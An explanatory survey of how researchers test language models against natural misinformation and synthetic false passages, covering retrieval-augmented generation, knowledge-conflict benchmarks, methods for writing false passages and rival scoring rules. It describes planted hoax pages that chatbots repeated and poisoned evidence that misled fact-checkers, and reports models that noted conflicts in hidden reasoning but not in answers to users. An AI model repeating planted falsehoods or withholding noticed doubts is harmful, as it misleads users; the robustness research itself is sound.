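# Natural misinformation and synthetic falsehoods as tests of language-model robustness

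## How language models are tested with false text

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes answers by making such predictions one after another. Much of the text comes from the web, and many chatbots built on these models also search the web, so false statements can reach a model during training or while it answers. Researchers test how these statements affect models. Some tests use natural misinformation, which is false or misleading text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as a propaganda article or a mistaken forum post. Others use synthetic falsehoods, which researchers make for the test with an editing rule, with another model or by hand.

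### Memory and supplied text

A model that receives only a question has to answer from what it learned in training. This knowledge is called parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave a model called BART the opening words "The Sun", with no document to draw on. BART completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*, which showed that the title was stored in its parameters.

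The facts a language model memorizes in training go out of date, and their sources are hard to trace. To address this, Lewis and colleagues proposed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and the model answers with them in its input. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of about 100 words. For each question, their system fetched the pieces that matched best, joined them to the question and had the language model BART write an answer. An operator could update the system by swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia, without changing the model. The system still drew on the model's memory, though. On one standard set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no fetched piece contained the answer.

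An answer can therefore come from memory, supplied text or both, and adding text can lower accuracy. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no text and 77.6% with clean retrieved text. Given irrelevant text, it declined every question, including those it could answer without any text.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries placed above its search results, use RAG and reach more than two billion users. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. They split the summaries into single claims and compared each claim with the pages that Google cited for it. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. Because this comparison checks only whether a summary matches its sources,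 it does not detect errors repeated from those sources.

Web access seems to have both helped and hurt chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that tracks falsehoods online, found in 2025 that chatbots were spreading false claims at twice the rate of a year earlier. Axios, in *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), linked the rise to two changes that had also made the chatbots more useful: their makers had connected them to the web and updated them to decline fewer questions. A later case shows how web access can lead to false answers. NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, cited an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik and repeated its claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site from a network of 13 fake news sites. But when researchers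 asked ChatGPT about such a petition in English, it warned that the figures appeared to come from Chinese state media and accounts tied to it, NPR reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

A model's memory is not fully reliable either, because its training data includes false web pages. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The models then generated the claim that police had arrested people for arson, even when they did not reproduce the posts' inflated number of arrests.

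### One test item, step by step

A typical test compares a model's answers before and after it receives a false passage. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gives an example with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. When asked "Who did Biden nominate to lead HHS [the US health department] in December 2020?" without the false passage, o4-mini correctly names Xavier Becerra.

o4-mini then gets the same question with a short passage that another model wrote for the test in the style of a news report. The passage presents Julian Castro as the nominee. When instructed to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to settle any conflict with the answer it believes correct, o4-mini still names Becerra. When instructed to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and to treat it as the primary basis for its answer, it names Castro. Asked when Microsoft's support for Windows 10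 ends, o4-mini gives the right date from memory, 14 October 2025. It keeps that answer under the first set of instructions, but under the second it gives the false passage's date, 10 October 2028.

The rest of the test depends on first asking the question without a passage. o4-mini had named Becerra unaided, so its later answer, "Castro", shows that the passage overrode an answer it had in memory. Without that first answer, "Castro" would show only that the model can read a passage. The examples also show how much the wording around a passage matters, since the passage stayed the same. Over 1,827 questions on events from January 2020 to April 2024, o4-mini gave the planted false answer 33.9% of the time under the milder instructions and 87.0% under the checking ones. Lai and Huang also gave each question a true passage. This is needed because a model that ignored every passage would never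 adopt a false one, but would be useless for RAG.

### When texts and memory disagree

Researchers call this sort of contradiction a knowledge conflict. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), sorts these conflicts by where the contradictory information comes from. In a context-memory conflict, such as the Becerra example, supplied text contradicts the model's memory. In an inter-context conflict, two supplied texts contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, which requires no supplied text, a model gives different answers to the same question when it is worded differently, because its training text was inconsistent.

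Inter-context conflicts occur even in reputable sources. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) collected 253 test items from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. In one item, the number of monks who know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse is three in one passage and two in another. In another item, one passage gives the number of survivors of the sinking of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives only the number aboard, 1,959, and the number of dead, 1,195, so a reader has to subtract to find the contradiction.

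A passage that conflicts with a model's memory may still be correct. It may be newer than the model's training data, in which case the model should follow it. Or the passage and the memory may concern different things with the same name. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore built separate sets of items in *CONFLICTBANK* for misinformation, change over time and words with several meanings. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes six types of conflict between supplied texts, including differences of perspective and detail. The seven models in that work fell short at resolving these conflicts and tended to favour whichever evidence came earlier in the input. No simple rule can handle every kind of conflict. For example, a model that always relied on its memory would reject every correction as well as every falsehood for which it had the right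 answer.

### Three families of benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks that use false text fall roughly into three groups, which differ in where the falsehood appears.

Misinformation tests ask a model questions that invite a known false belief, and count an answer as a success if it does not repeat that belief. The classic example is *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), which has 817 questions on health, law, finance, politics and other subjects that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions come with no false passage, so any misconception the model repeats comes from its training. In the 2021 results, which are now out of date, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. Lin and colleagues explained that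 a model that learns to imitate human text better will also imitate human errors better.

More recent tests of this kind question finished products with web access. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading question ("why did this happen?") about each, and in July 2026 they asked six widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. Because the chatbots could search the web, the results reflect both the models' memory and the text they retrieved, and the test can't separate the two because it didn't also question the chatbots without retrieved text.

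Claim verification tests give a model a claim, along with either evidence or a collection to search for evidence, and measure whether the model labels the claim correctly. In FEVER, a widely used dataset on which Lewis and colleagues also tested their RAG system, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports the claim, refutes it, or does not provide enough information to judge it. The claim may be false, but the evidence is normally sound. Researchers can also corrupt the evidence, and Xu and colleagues cite work in which fabricated documents markedly lowered the accuracy of automated fact-checkers.

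Knowledge-conflict tests give a model a question and one or more passages that contradict its memory or each other. Depending on the test, success means following the text or giving the true answer. The Becerra item belongs to this family. The falsehood is presented as evidence, and the question need not hint at it. These tests rely heavily on synthetic falsehoods. Of the eleven datasets in Xu and colleagues' survey, five set supplied text against memory, and all five use conflicts created by swapping names or having a language model write the text.

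A model that does well on one family of tests may not do well on another. For example, it may correctly label a statement false when asked about it, but miss the same statement in the middle of a retrieved page while answering a question about something else.

### One false claim in two forms

In June 2026 Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery that is a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Kremlin-aligned outlets and accounts claimed that Ukraine had done the damage. NPR and NewsGuard included this claim in their test by asking chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Every chatbot that got the question pointed out that its premise was wrong.

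The quickest way to write a false passage for a model is entity substitution, which means replacing one name in a true sentence. For example, "In June 2026 Russian forces shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery" becomes "In June 2026 Ukrainian forces shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery". The new sentence is grammatical but false, and it includes no reason to believe it. If it came from a longer report, the rest of the report would still describe a Russian attack.

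Someone who wanted others to accept the claim that Ukraine shelled the monastery would write something different, such as a forum post that opens with the photographs of the damage, asks who gains from them, mentions an unnamed witness, and dismisses the official account as what one would expect from that side. The post might never state the claim outright, but readers would still come away with that idea, and a program that searched for the false sentence would not find it.

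There is some evidence that such differences matter. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a passage in which a substitution had made London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT was told to answer from the passage but still answered "Washington D.C." They suggest that words left over from the original, such as the monument's name, still pointed to the true answer. They then had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting false answers. One presents Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing a government website, a royal palace and several museums. Models were highly receptive to such passages when they had no other evidence. Both kinds of passage are synthetic, however, so the comparison does not show how models would respond to a post by a real person.

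Natural misinformation could mislead a model more or less than synthetic falsehoods do. The forum post might be more effective because it argues for its claim and has no leftover words that contradict it. But it also relies on an unnamed witness and has a clear agenda, and a model may have learned to discount text like that. The claim's history may matter too. A falsehood that has really circulated has been repeated and perhaps fact-checked, unlike one that a script created last week by swapping a name. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools err more often where dubious sources abound and reliable ones are scarce, and that fact-checking articles may help models greatly once they enter the training data.

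Published results differ. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests models that search a small artificial internet, the accuracy of every leading model tested collapsed when one false article appeared at the top of the search results, even though the models could still reach true articles. The chatbots in the NPR and NewsGuard test mostly resisted real propaganda on the real web. But the two tests differ in their questions, search results and scoring as well as in who wrote the false text, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the different results. It remains unclear whether models respond differently to natural misinformation and synthetic falsehoods when other things are equal, and whether testing with only one of them gives a wrong picture of how models behave in use.

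## What makes a falsehood natural or synthetic

A misleading Facebook post and a sentence with a swapped name differ in at least four ways, and the terms "natural" and "synthetic" cover all four. Researchers need to identify these differences before they can compare the two kinds of false text with other things equal.

A false claim may come from someone who believed it or spread it for their own reasons, or a researcher may have invented it for the test. A person, a program or a language model may have written the text. The text may belong to a real document with a date and other contents, or it may stand alone. Some researchers keep every passage they make or find, while others keep only those that have already fooled a model.

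These properties usually go together. The Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires made claims that people were spreading, in their own words, on a real site. The passage that presents Julian Castro as Biden's nominee makes a claim invented for the test, was worded by a model, and only looks like a news report. If a model rejected a bushfire post and accepted the Castro passage, any of these differences could be the reason.

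### Making false passages

Entity substitution changes the least. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote a program that finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, then replaces every mention of that answer in the accompanying passage. For a question about whom the US fought in the First World War, it replaces Germany with Taiwan, so the passage reads "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917".

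The rule for choosing the replacement determines what the test measures. In one passage, Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. If the program draws a random person from the other answers in the dataset, it may replace him with the fashion designer Mary Quant. If it draws an answer of a different type, it may replace him with the United Nations, which tests common sense. It can also choose by fame, measured in Wikipedia page views, or use another name for the same person. "Simon Peter" leaves the passage true, so it tests whether a change of wording alone affects the model's answer.

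Substitution has the advantage that the two versions of a passage differ only in the answer. However, it can leave behind text that fits the original answer, like the Washington Monument in the passage that made London the capital of the USA. It can also make the passage ungrammatical. Longpre and colleagues judged 84% of random same-type replacements grammatical, compared with 98% of the original answers. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) notes that damaged grammar can itself lower a model's performance, so some of the measured effect may not be due to falsehood.

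Other researchers avoid leftover text by starting from a database. Wikidata, a public database of facts, stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Thomas Ong, citizen of, Singapore). A script replaces Singapore with Pakistan and inserts the triple into a sentence template. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the evidence in CounterFact, a widely used dataset of this type, either repeats the false claim or restores the true object in the same sentence. Such items suit researchers who want to trace how a model comes to answer from memory or from the text, because almost nothing else varies. But a model in use would rarely retrieve a page that contained only one sentence.

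A language model can supply the missing prose. For *CONFLICTBANK*, Su and colleagues took 2.9 million facts from Wikidata, replaced the object of each with another of the same type and turned the result into a short claim. They then had Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, write supporting text in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report. They removed refusals, used another model to check that the text supported the false claim, and checked that it contradicted the true evidence. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed much the same steps but wrote each false claim in six styles, including a blog post and "confident language". They can therefore vary only the style of a claim, which is hard to do with text found on the web.

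This method produces less varied text because one model writes millions of passages. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that model-written false text is often more predictable and more uniform in vocabulary than human misinformation. In its main experiments, the model under test had also written the false passages, so it might have responded differently to them than to text from other sources. Reruns on models from another family only partly addressed this problem.

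Recent work imitates real documents more closely. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* prompts a model to match the tone of the original evidence and to change the findings or cite different methods, instead of just adding "not". In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a model writes forum posts and academic papers, each with an institution and a web address, that all repeat the same false conclusion and figures. *The Synthetic Web* uses GPT-5 to generate entire websites, some deliberately unreliable, with invented studies and quotations.

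A model cannot have learned anything about an invented world during training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses fictional people, buildings and events, and changes one attribute of each, for example by moving a budget up or down by as much as 20%. Any preference for one version must therefore come from the supplied text or the source attached to it. But neither version is true, so the test can show which sources a model favors but not whether it keeps to a fact it learned in training.

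Researchers can also insert a falsehood into an existing document. In *RECALL*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this with descriptions of scientific terms. They took a random sentence from one term's description, replaced the term's name with another's, and added the sentence to the other term's description. ChatGPT had paraphrased the descriptions, so only part of the wording was human. For a medical test, researchers added one invented recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one note that advised patients bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

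Insertion lets researchers choose the falsehood and where it appears, while the surrounding text stays close to what a model would process in use. However, nothing in the document leads up to the false sentence. A clinician who believed cold milk would help might have explained why, or prescribed other things consistent with it.

### Collecting misleading text

Researchers can get natural misinformation from fact-checking organizations, which find false claims and establish that they are false. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,648 claims made by US presidential candidates from PolitiFact, which rates claims on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". The paper reduces the scale to true and false and leaves out the intermediate ratings, because a document can hardly mislead anyone about a half-true claim. This makes scoring simple but removes many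 of the claims that mix truth with distortion. Fact-checkers also choose prominent claims, and a model's training data may include their verdicts.

Zeng and colleagues found documents for their RAGuard dataset by having GPT-4 suggest search terms for each claim, running a Google search limited to Reddit and keeping the top ten posts. GPT-4 then judged the claim from each post alone. If its verdict was wrong, they labelled the post "misleading". This takes little work and the posts are real, but the label only shows that GPT-4 made a mistake, so an accurate post that it misread would also be labelled misleading.

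The labelling also builds selection into the data. GPT-4 went wrong on 1,812 of the 16,331 posts (11%), but by definition it went wrong on every post labelled "misleading". Other models may share some of its weaknesses, so their error rate on those posts alone would not show how often Reddit posts mislead them. Synthetic falsehoods can be selected just as easily, for example by making a thousand entity substitutions and keeping the hundred that worked.

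Ordinary web search avoids this. Hagström and colleagues built the DRUID dataset from 1,329 fact-checked claims. For each claim, they collected the top 20 results from both Google and Bing, cut the pages into paragraphs and used a ranking model to pick the most relevant. Two paid annotators then judged whether each paragraph supported or refuted the claim. Half of the paragraphs had no clear stance or were not enough to settle the matter. Of all the collecting methods, this comes closest to what a RAG system receives, but it offers little control. False paragraphs have no matching true versions, and some results come from fact-checkers' own pages, which reveal the verdict.

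Text found by searching for a topic may also contain few falsehoods about any particular claim. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022), machine-written disinformation lowered the performance of the systems of the time by about 40%, while news articles crawled from the web lowered it by about 3%. The crawl selected articles by keyword, whether or not they were false. Much of the gap probably arises because a generated passage targets the specific claim being checked, while an article on the same subject may never mention it.

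Wikipedia is useful because its editors mark problems and keep old versions. For *WikiContradict*, Hou and colleagues checked 261 tags that editors had placed on inconsistent articles and found 130 of them valid. Checking and annotating a tag took around half an hour, which helps explain why the benchmark is small. The wording is the editors' own, apart from small changes such as replacing "she" with a name. The items don't establish which of the two passages is right, so they can test whether a model notices a disagreement but not whether it resists an error.

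*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) uses Wikipedia's revision histories instead. A classifier picked out some 305,000 edited sentences from about 200 million revisions, and annotators found that 35% of the edits changed a fact. The annotators then wrote claims that one version supported and the other refuted. One edit raised total sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the claim that fewer than 5 million had been sold fits only the older sentence. The paired sentences are almost as closely matched as those made by entity substitution, but people wrote them for Wikipedia's readers. However, most of these edits update figures that change over time, and the older sentence was usually true when its author wrote it. For facts that stay the same, Schuster and colleagues had annotators rewrite sentences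 by hand, so the dataset contains both real and synthetic revisions.

### Cases that mix the properties

Several kinds of text are natural in one respect and synthetic in another. The last column applies the usual definitions of the two terms.

| Case | Origin of the claim | Author of the words | Surrounding document | Kept because it fooled a model? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital note with one invented recommendation | Researchers | Hospital staff, except for the added recommendation | Real note | No | Synthetic |
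| Reddit post kept because it misled GPT-4 | People in political debate | A Reddit user | Real post | Yes | Natural |
| Wikipedia vandalism | The vandal | The vandal | Real article by other editors | No | Natural |
| Hoax page planted to test chatbots | Researchers or a journalist | The same people | Page made for the test, on a real site | No | Synthetic |
| AI-written article on the open web | Often nobody before the model wrote it | A language model | Real web page | No | Neither |
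| Human myth rewritten by a model for a test | People who spread it | A language model | None, or an imitation news item | No | Synthetic |

Whether a falsehood is labeled natural or synthetic may have little to do with its text. A vandal who changes a date in a Wikipedia article does by hand what entity substitution does by program, and the two results could be identical. A model would then have no way to respond to them differently. A claim's origin can therefore affect the model's response only through the claim's wording, the document it appears in, and what the model learned about it in training. A vandal's new date is probably as unfamiliar to a model as a researcher's. Vandalism may also rarely last long on popular pages, where, as Schuster and colleagues note, editors usually correct disinformation quickly.

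A hoax begins as a synthetic falsehood but can become natural misinformation when people repeat it in good faith. In early 2024 the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. They left obvious clues that it was fake, including thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT still began to describe the condition as real, and some scientists cited the preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

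A planted page can also take effect quickly. A BBC journalist published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. Hoaxes like these test a real search system on the live web, which most synthetic tests do not. But their subjects are so obscure that probably no accurate page contradicted them, whereas many pages contradict a well-known health myth.

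AI-written articles fit neither definition, because a machine wrote them but not for a test. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. Chatbots also cite such pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and a detection program classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated.

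Machine-written text can contain frequent errors even if most of it is true. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a manual check found at least one made-up claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of 100 newspaper articles that a detector had classed as AI-generated and in 5 of 100 classed as human-written. Machine wording is therefore no longer a sign that a test is unrealistic, and a test that used only human-written text would miss part of what models now retrieve.

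When a language model rewrites a human-made myth, the claim comes from a person but the wording comes from the model. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, gave ChatGPT false news stories that PolitiFact had checked and asked it to make them more convincing without changing the content. Ten people then judged whether news items were factual. They identified 40.7% of the human-written false stories as false, compared with 38.4% of the stories ChatGPT had only paraphrased and 24.2% of those it had made more convincing. So a change of style can make the same claim more deceptive, at least to human readers.

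### Misleading without a false sentence

Natural and synthetic falsehoods also differ in how they mislead, which the four properties don't cover. An edit usually makes one sentence false, and anyone with a reference work can check it. Natural misinformation often has no such sentence. Zeng and colleagues write that the misleading posts in their data rarely contain explicit falsehoods and mostly work through framing, omission or biased presentation. Suppose a post correctly reports that burglaries in a city rose by a tenth last year but omits that they had halved over the previous decade. A reader who relies on the post may wrongly reject the claim that the city is safer than it used to be, even though every sentence in the post is true.

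Outdated text is another example. The older Prius figure was once accurate, and other pages may still repeat it. Synthetic datasets have trouble reproducing this. Su and colleagues simulate change over time by attaching future dates to false facts, such as the claim that Elon Musk is the CEO of Google in 2035, to avoid conflicts with what a model has already learned. Peng and colleagues do the same. But a model may well have learned a real outdated fact from text written when it was true, which isn't possible for a claim about 2035.

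Synthetic text can be subtler. Chen and Shu also asked ChatGPT to turn true passages into misinformation, for example by leaving facts incomplete or making descriptions ambiguous, and it complied in 87 of 100 attempts. But quality filters tend to remove such subtle text. Su and colleagues kept only passages that clearly supported the false claim, a rule that would probably have excluded the burglary post.

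Such rules are useful because they give researchers a specific wrong answer to look for in the model's reply. When a researcher has replaced Germany with Taiwan, that answer is "Taiwan". The burglary post contains no such answer, so a researcher can only ask the model to judge a related claim. If the choice is between true and false, a model that guesses will be right about half the time.

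## What counts as resisting a false passage

To judge an answer, a researcher needs to know whether the passage is true and what the model would have answered without it. Suppose someone asks who won the 2017–18 Champions League, the main competition for European football clubs. The true answer is Real Madrid. A model may remember that or wrongly remember Liverpool, the losing finalist. The passage in its input may name Real Madrid or falsely name Barcelona, which makes four possible cases.

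| Memory | Passage | A good answer | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (Real Madrid) | True (Real Madrid) | Real Madrid | Whether extra text unsettles a right answer |
| Right (Real Madrid) | False (Barcelona) | Real Madrid, ideally with a warning that the passage differs | Resistance |
| Wrong (Liverpool) | True (Real Madrid) | Real Madrid | Willingness to learn |
| Wrong (Liverpool) | False (Barcelona) | An admission of doubt | Whether the model recognizes the limits of its knowledge |

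A test measures resistance to a false passage only when the model's remembered answer is correct. Suppose a model wrongly remembers an answer as Liverpool and then reads a false passage that gives Barcelona. Its answer will be wrong whether it keeps Liverpool or switches to Barcelona, so counting the question as a failure of resistance would confuse a lack of knowledge with a tendency to believe false passages. Measuring whether a model accepts corrections requires a separate test, in which true passages contradict wrong remembered answers.

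Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, average a model's accuracy with true passages and its accuracy with false ones into a single score, which they call situated faithfulness. A model could in principle answer every question correctly with true passages, but they argue that with false ones it can do no better than it does from memory, since a wrong passage cannot supply a missing fact. A model that knows 70 of 100 answers can therefore score at most 85%. Correct guesses on multiple-choice questions can raise a model's score above this limit, but the limit explains why a low score with false passages may reflect a poor memory.

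### Opposite scoring rules

Two benchmarks can score the same behaviour in opposite ways. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) had a language model write long passages that support wrong answers to grade-school science questions. One passage states that wood is magnetic. A model that is given this passage and asked why a tree branch floats on water earns the point for choosing "wood is magnetic" rather than "wood is buoyant". GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but scored 47.5% under this rule with the passages. Ming and colleagues treat the gap as a failure of faithfulness, which means answering according to the supplied text, whether or not it is true.

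RECALL, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, counts a model as robust if it gives the true answer even when the passage it reads is false. The questions cover scientific terms and historical events. The model reads a passage edited to include a false answer, then chooses between that answer and the true one. Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, chose correctly on 62.2% of the event questions with no passage and on 12.8% with the edited one. A model that always followed the passage would score zero on these questions but 100% on FaithEval's counterfactual task, which counts the passage's answer as correct.

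Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, later reused FaithEval's passages but counted the remembered answer as correct, whereas FaithEval's original rule counts it as a failure. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using only questions that all five models repeatedly answered correctly without a passage. The models adopted the false answer least often on FaithEval, while on every other dataset in the comparison they adopted it in most cases. Luo and colleagues suggest that openly counterfactual claims are easy to resist.

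There are good arguments for both rules. Ming and colleagues point to medicine, finance and law, where an answer the supplied documents don't support can have serious consequences and reduce users' trust. Longpre and colleagues add that a model that ignores its documents is harder to interpret and gives outdated answers when facts change after training. Liu and colleagues argue that users want a correct answer even when a search returns a bad page.

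The disagreement is largely about who checks the documents. If a hospital has approved a dosing guide, a model that replaces the guide's figures with ones from its training data is dangerous, and that data may well be older than the guide. If the text comes from an open web search, perhaps nobody has checked it, and what the model learned in training may be the only safeguard. Longpre and colleagues generally want models to follow the substituted answer, but they accept that a model may have good reason to doubt a passage in which that answer makes no sense.

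An instruction can determine whether a model should be faithful to a passage or robust to its errors. "Answer only from this document, even if you think it is wrong" calls for faithfulness, while "Give the true answer; this document may contain errors" calls for robustness. FaithEval's prompt tells the model to use only the information in the context, so a model that answers "wood is magnetic" is following instructions. That answer doesn't show that the model would repeat the claim to someone who asked why wood floats without restricting it to the context.

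Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested how much the instruction matters. Five models received the same 100 questions, each with one false sentence, such as a claim that David Nutter directed an obscure film that Gus Trikonis directed. When told to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. When told that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. In a larger run with no instruction, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini adopted the false sentence at least 97% of the time, even for the most popular third of the subjects. These models seem to follow a document by default, so a test that leaves out the instruction measures faithfulness to the document more than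 its designers may intend.

Liu and colleagues had much less success in 2023 with a similar instruction, which told four open models to trust their own knowledge when it conflicted with the text. On historical events, the share of remembered answers that the models lost fell only from 83.5% to 80.2%. The instruction also caused errors where the edit had left the answer intact. One passage gave false dates for the trial of Joan of Arc but correctly named Pierre Cauchon as the judge. ChatGLM2, a small Chinese model, answered correctly without the instruction, but with it chose Jean d'Estivet, whom the passage never mentions. The instruction seems to have made the model rely less on the whole passage, including the true parts.

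The right rule also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) gives the example of a language model that grades other models' answers. Such a model has to weigh the supplied text against its own knowledge and can't rely on either alone.

An answer can satisfy both rules if it reports the conflict, for example "The document says Barcelona, but Real Madrid won." Luo and colleagues argue that models should do this, but found that only about a third of responses in their multiple-choice test did. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in the explanation written for the user. All five models kept the true answer more often when they flagged the conflict. In a second test, the models had to use a false document for a task such as drafting a leaflet. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged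 a problem fell from nearly all to about a quarter. A benchmark that records only the chosen letter does not show whether a model that gave a false answer also warned the user.

### Keeping an old answer

Two widely cited experiments seem to give conflicting results on how often models still give their original answer when a passage contradicts it. In one, Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They kept the questions it answered correctly with the original passage, then used entity substitution to change the answer in the passage. A version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so in up to 75%. As model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the original answer's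 share of all original and substitute answers rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions seen in training.

When T5 is given a passage saying that the US declared war on Taiwan in 1917 and still answers "Germany", the answer must come from memory. But if it answers "Taiwan", the right answer may never have been in its memory, because its earlier answer of "Germany" could have come from the original passage. A test of resistance requires questions that the model can answer correctly from memory, and the selection of questions doesn't guarantee this. Longpre and colleagues also count "Germany" as an error, but a user who wanted the truth would be glad of it.

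Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, reversed the set-up. They wanted to know how often models correct a wrong memory when they read an accurate document. They worked in three stages:

1. They asked each question without a document and recorded the model's answer.
2. They removed the questions it had answered correctly, along with those where its answer did not contradict the document.
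3. They asked the remaining questions again with the document, and sorted the new answers into correct updates, unchanged answers and new errors.

In one item, a model answers from memory that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the document correctly says it was cholera. Across six question sets, including Natural Questions and NewsQA, the open models Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On NewsQA, T5 had gone back to its original answer up to 75% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral each switched to the correct answer in about 77% of cases on average and to a different wrong answer in about 21%.

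Kortukov and colleagues changed the truth of the passage as well as its origin, so their results are not enough to conclude that models resist synthetic text and accept natural text. Their documents were accurate, whereas the substituted passages were false. An accurate document usually fits the other things a model knows, and an edited one may still contain details that point to the original answer. Either could explain why the models accepted the accurate documents more readily, even if the origin of the text made no difference.

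The memories also differed in accuracy, and a model that wrongly remembers malaria may hold that answer less firmly than one that correctly remembers Germany. Jeripity Venkata offers some evidence from a version of the test in which the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false sentence for 83% of the questions it had got wrong on its own and 57% of those it had got right. For the other four models, the gap was under five percentage points and not statistically significant, so this explanation may apply to only some models.

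The models and prompts also differed. T5 had been trained on the question sets, whereas Llama 2 and the others were chat models prompted to extract the answer from the context. To isolate the effect of origin, researchers would have to give the same model the same prompt and false passages of both kinds, using questions it already answers correctly without a passage.

Kortukov and colleagues infer from their low figures that models rarely ignore retrieved corrections in practice. That is reassuring for a system that searches trusted documents, the use they had in mind. The same readiness to update could be a weakness in a system that searches the open web, but an experiment with only true documents cannot measure how serious a weakness it is.

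In the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer, they also found what they call parametric bias. A model is more likely to keep a wrong remembered answer if that answer also appears somewhere in the document. For example, one question is who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. In the document, Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A model that remembers the answer as Beyoncé is more likely to keep it than if the document didn't mention her. For Llama 2 7B, the remembered answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases.

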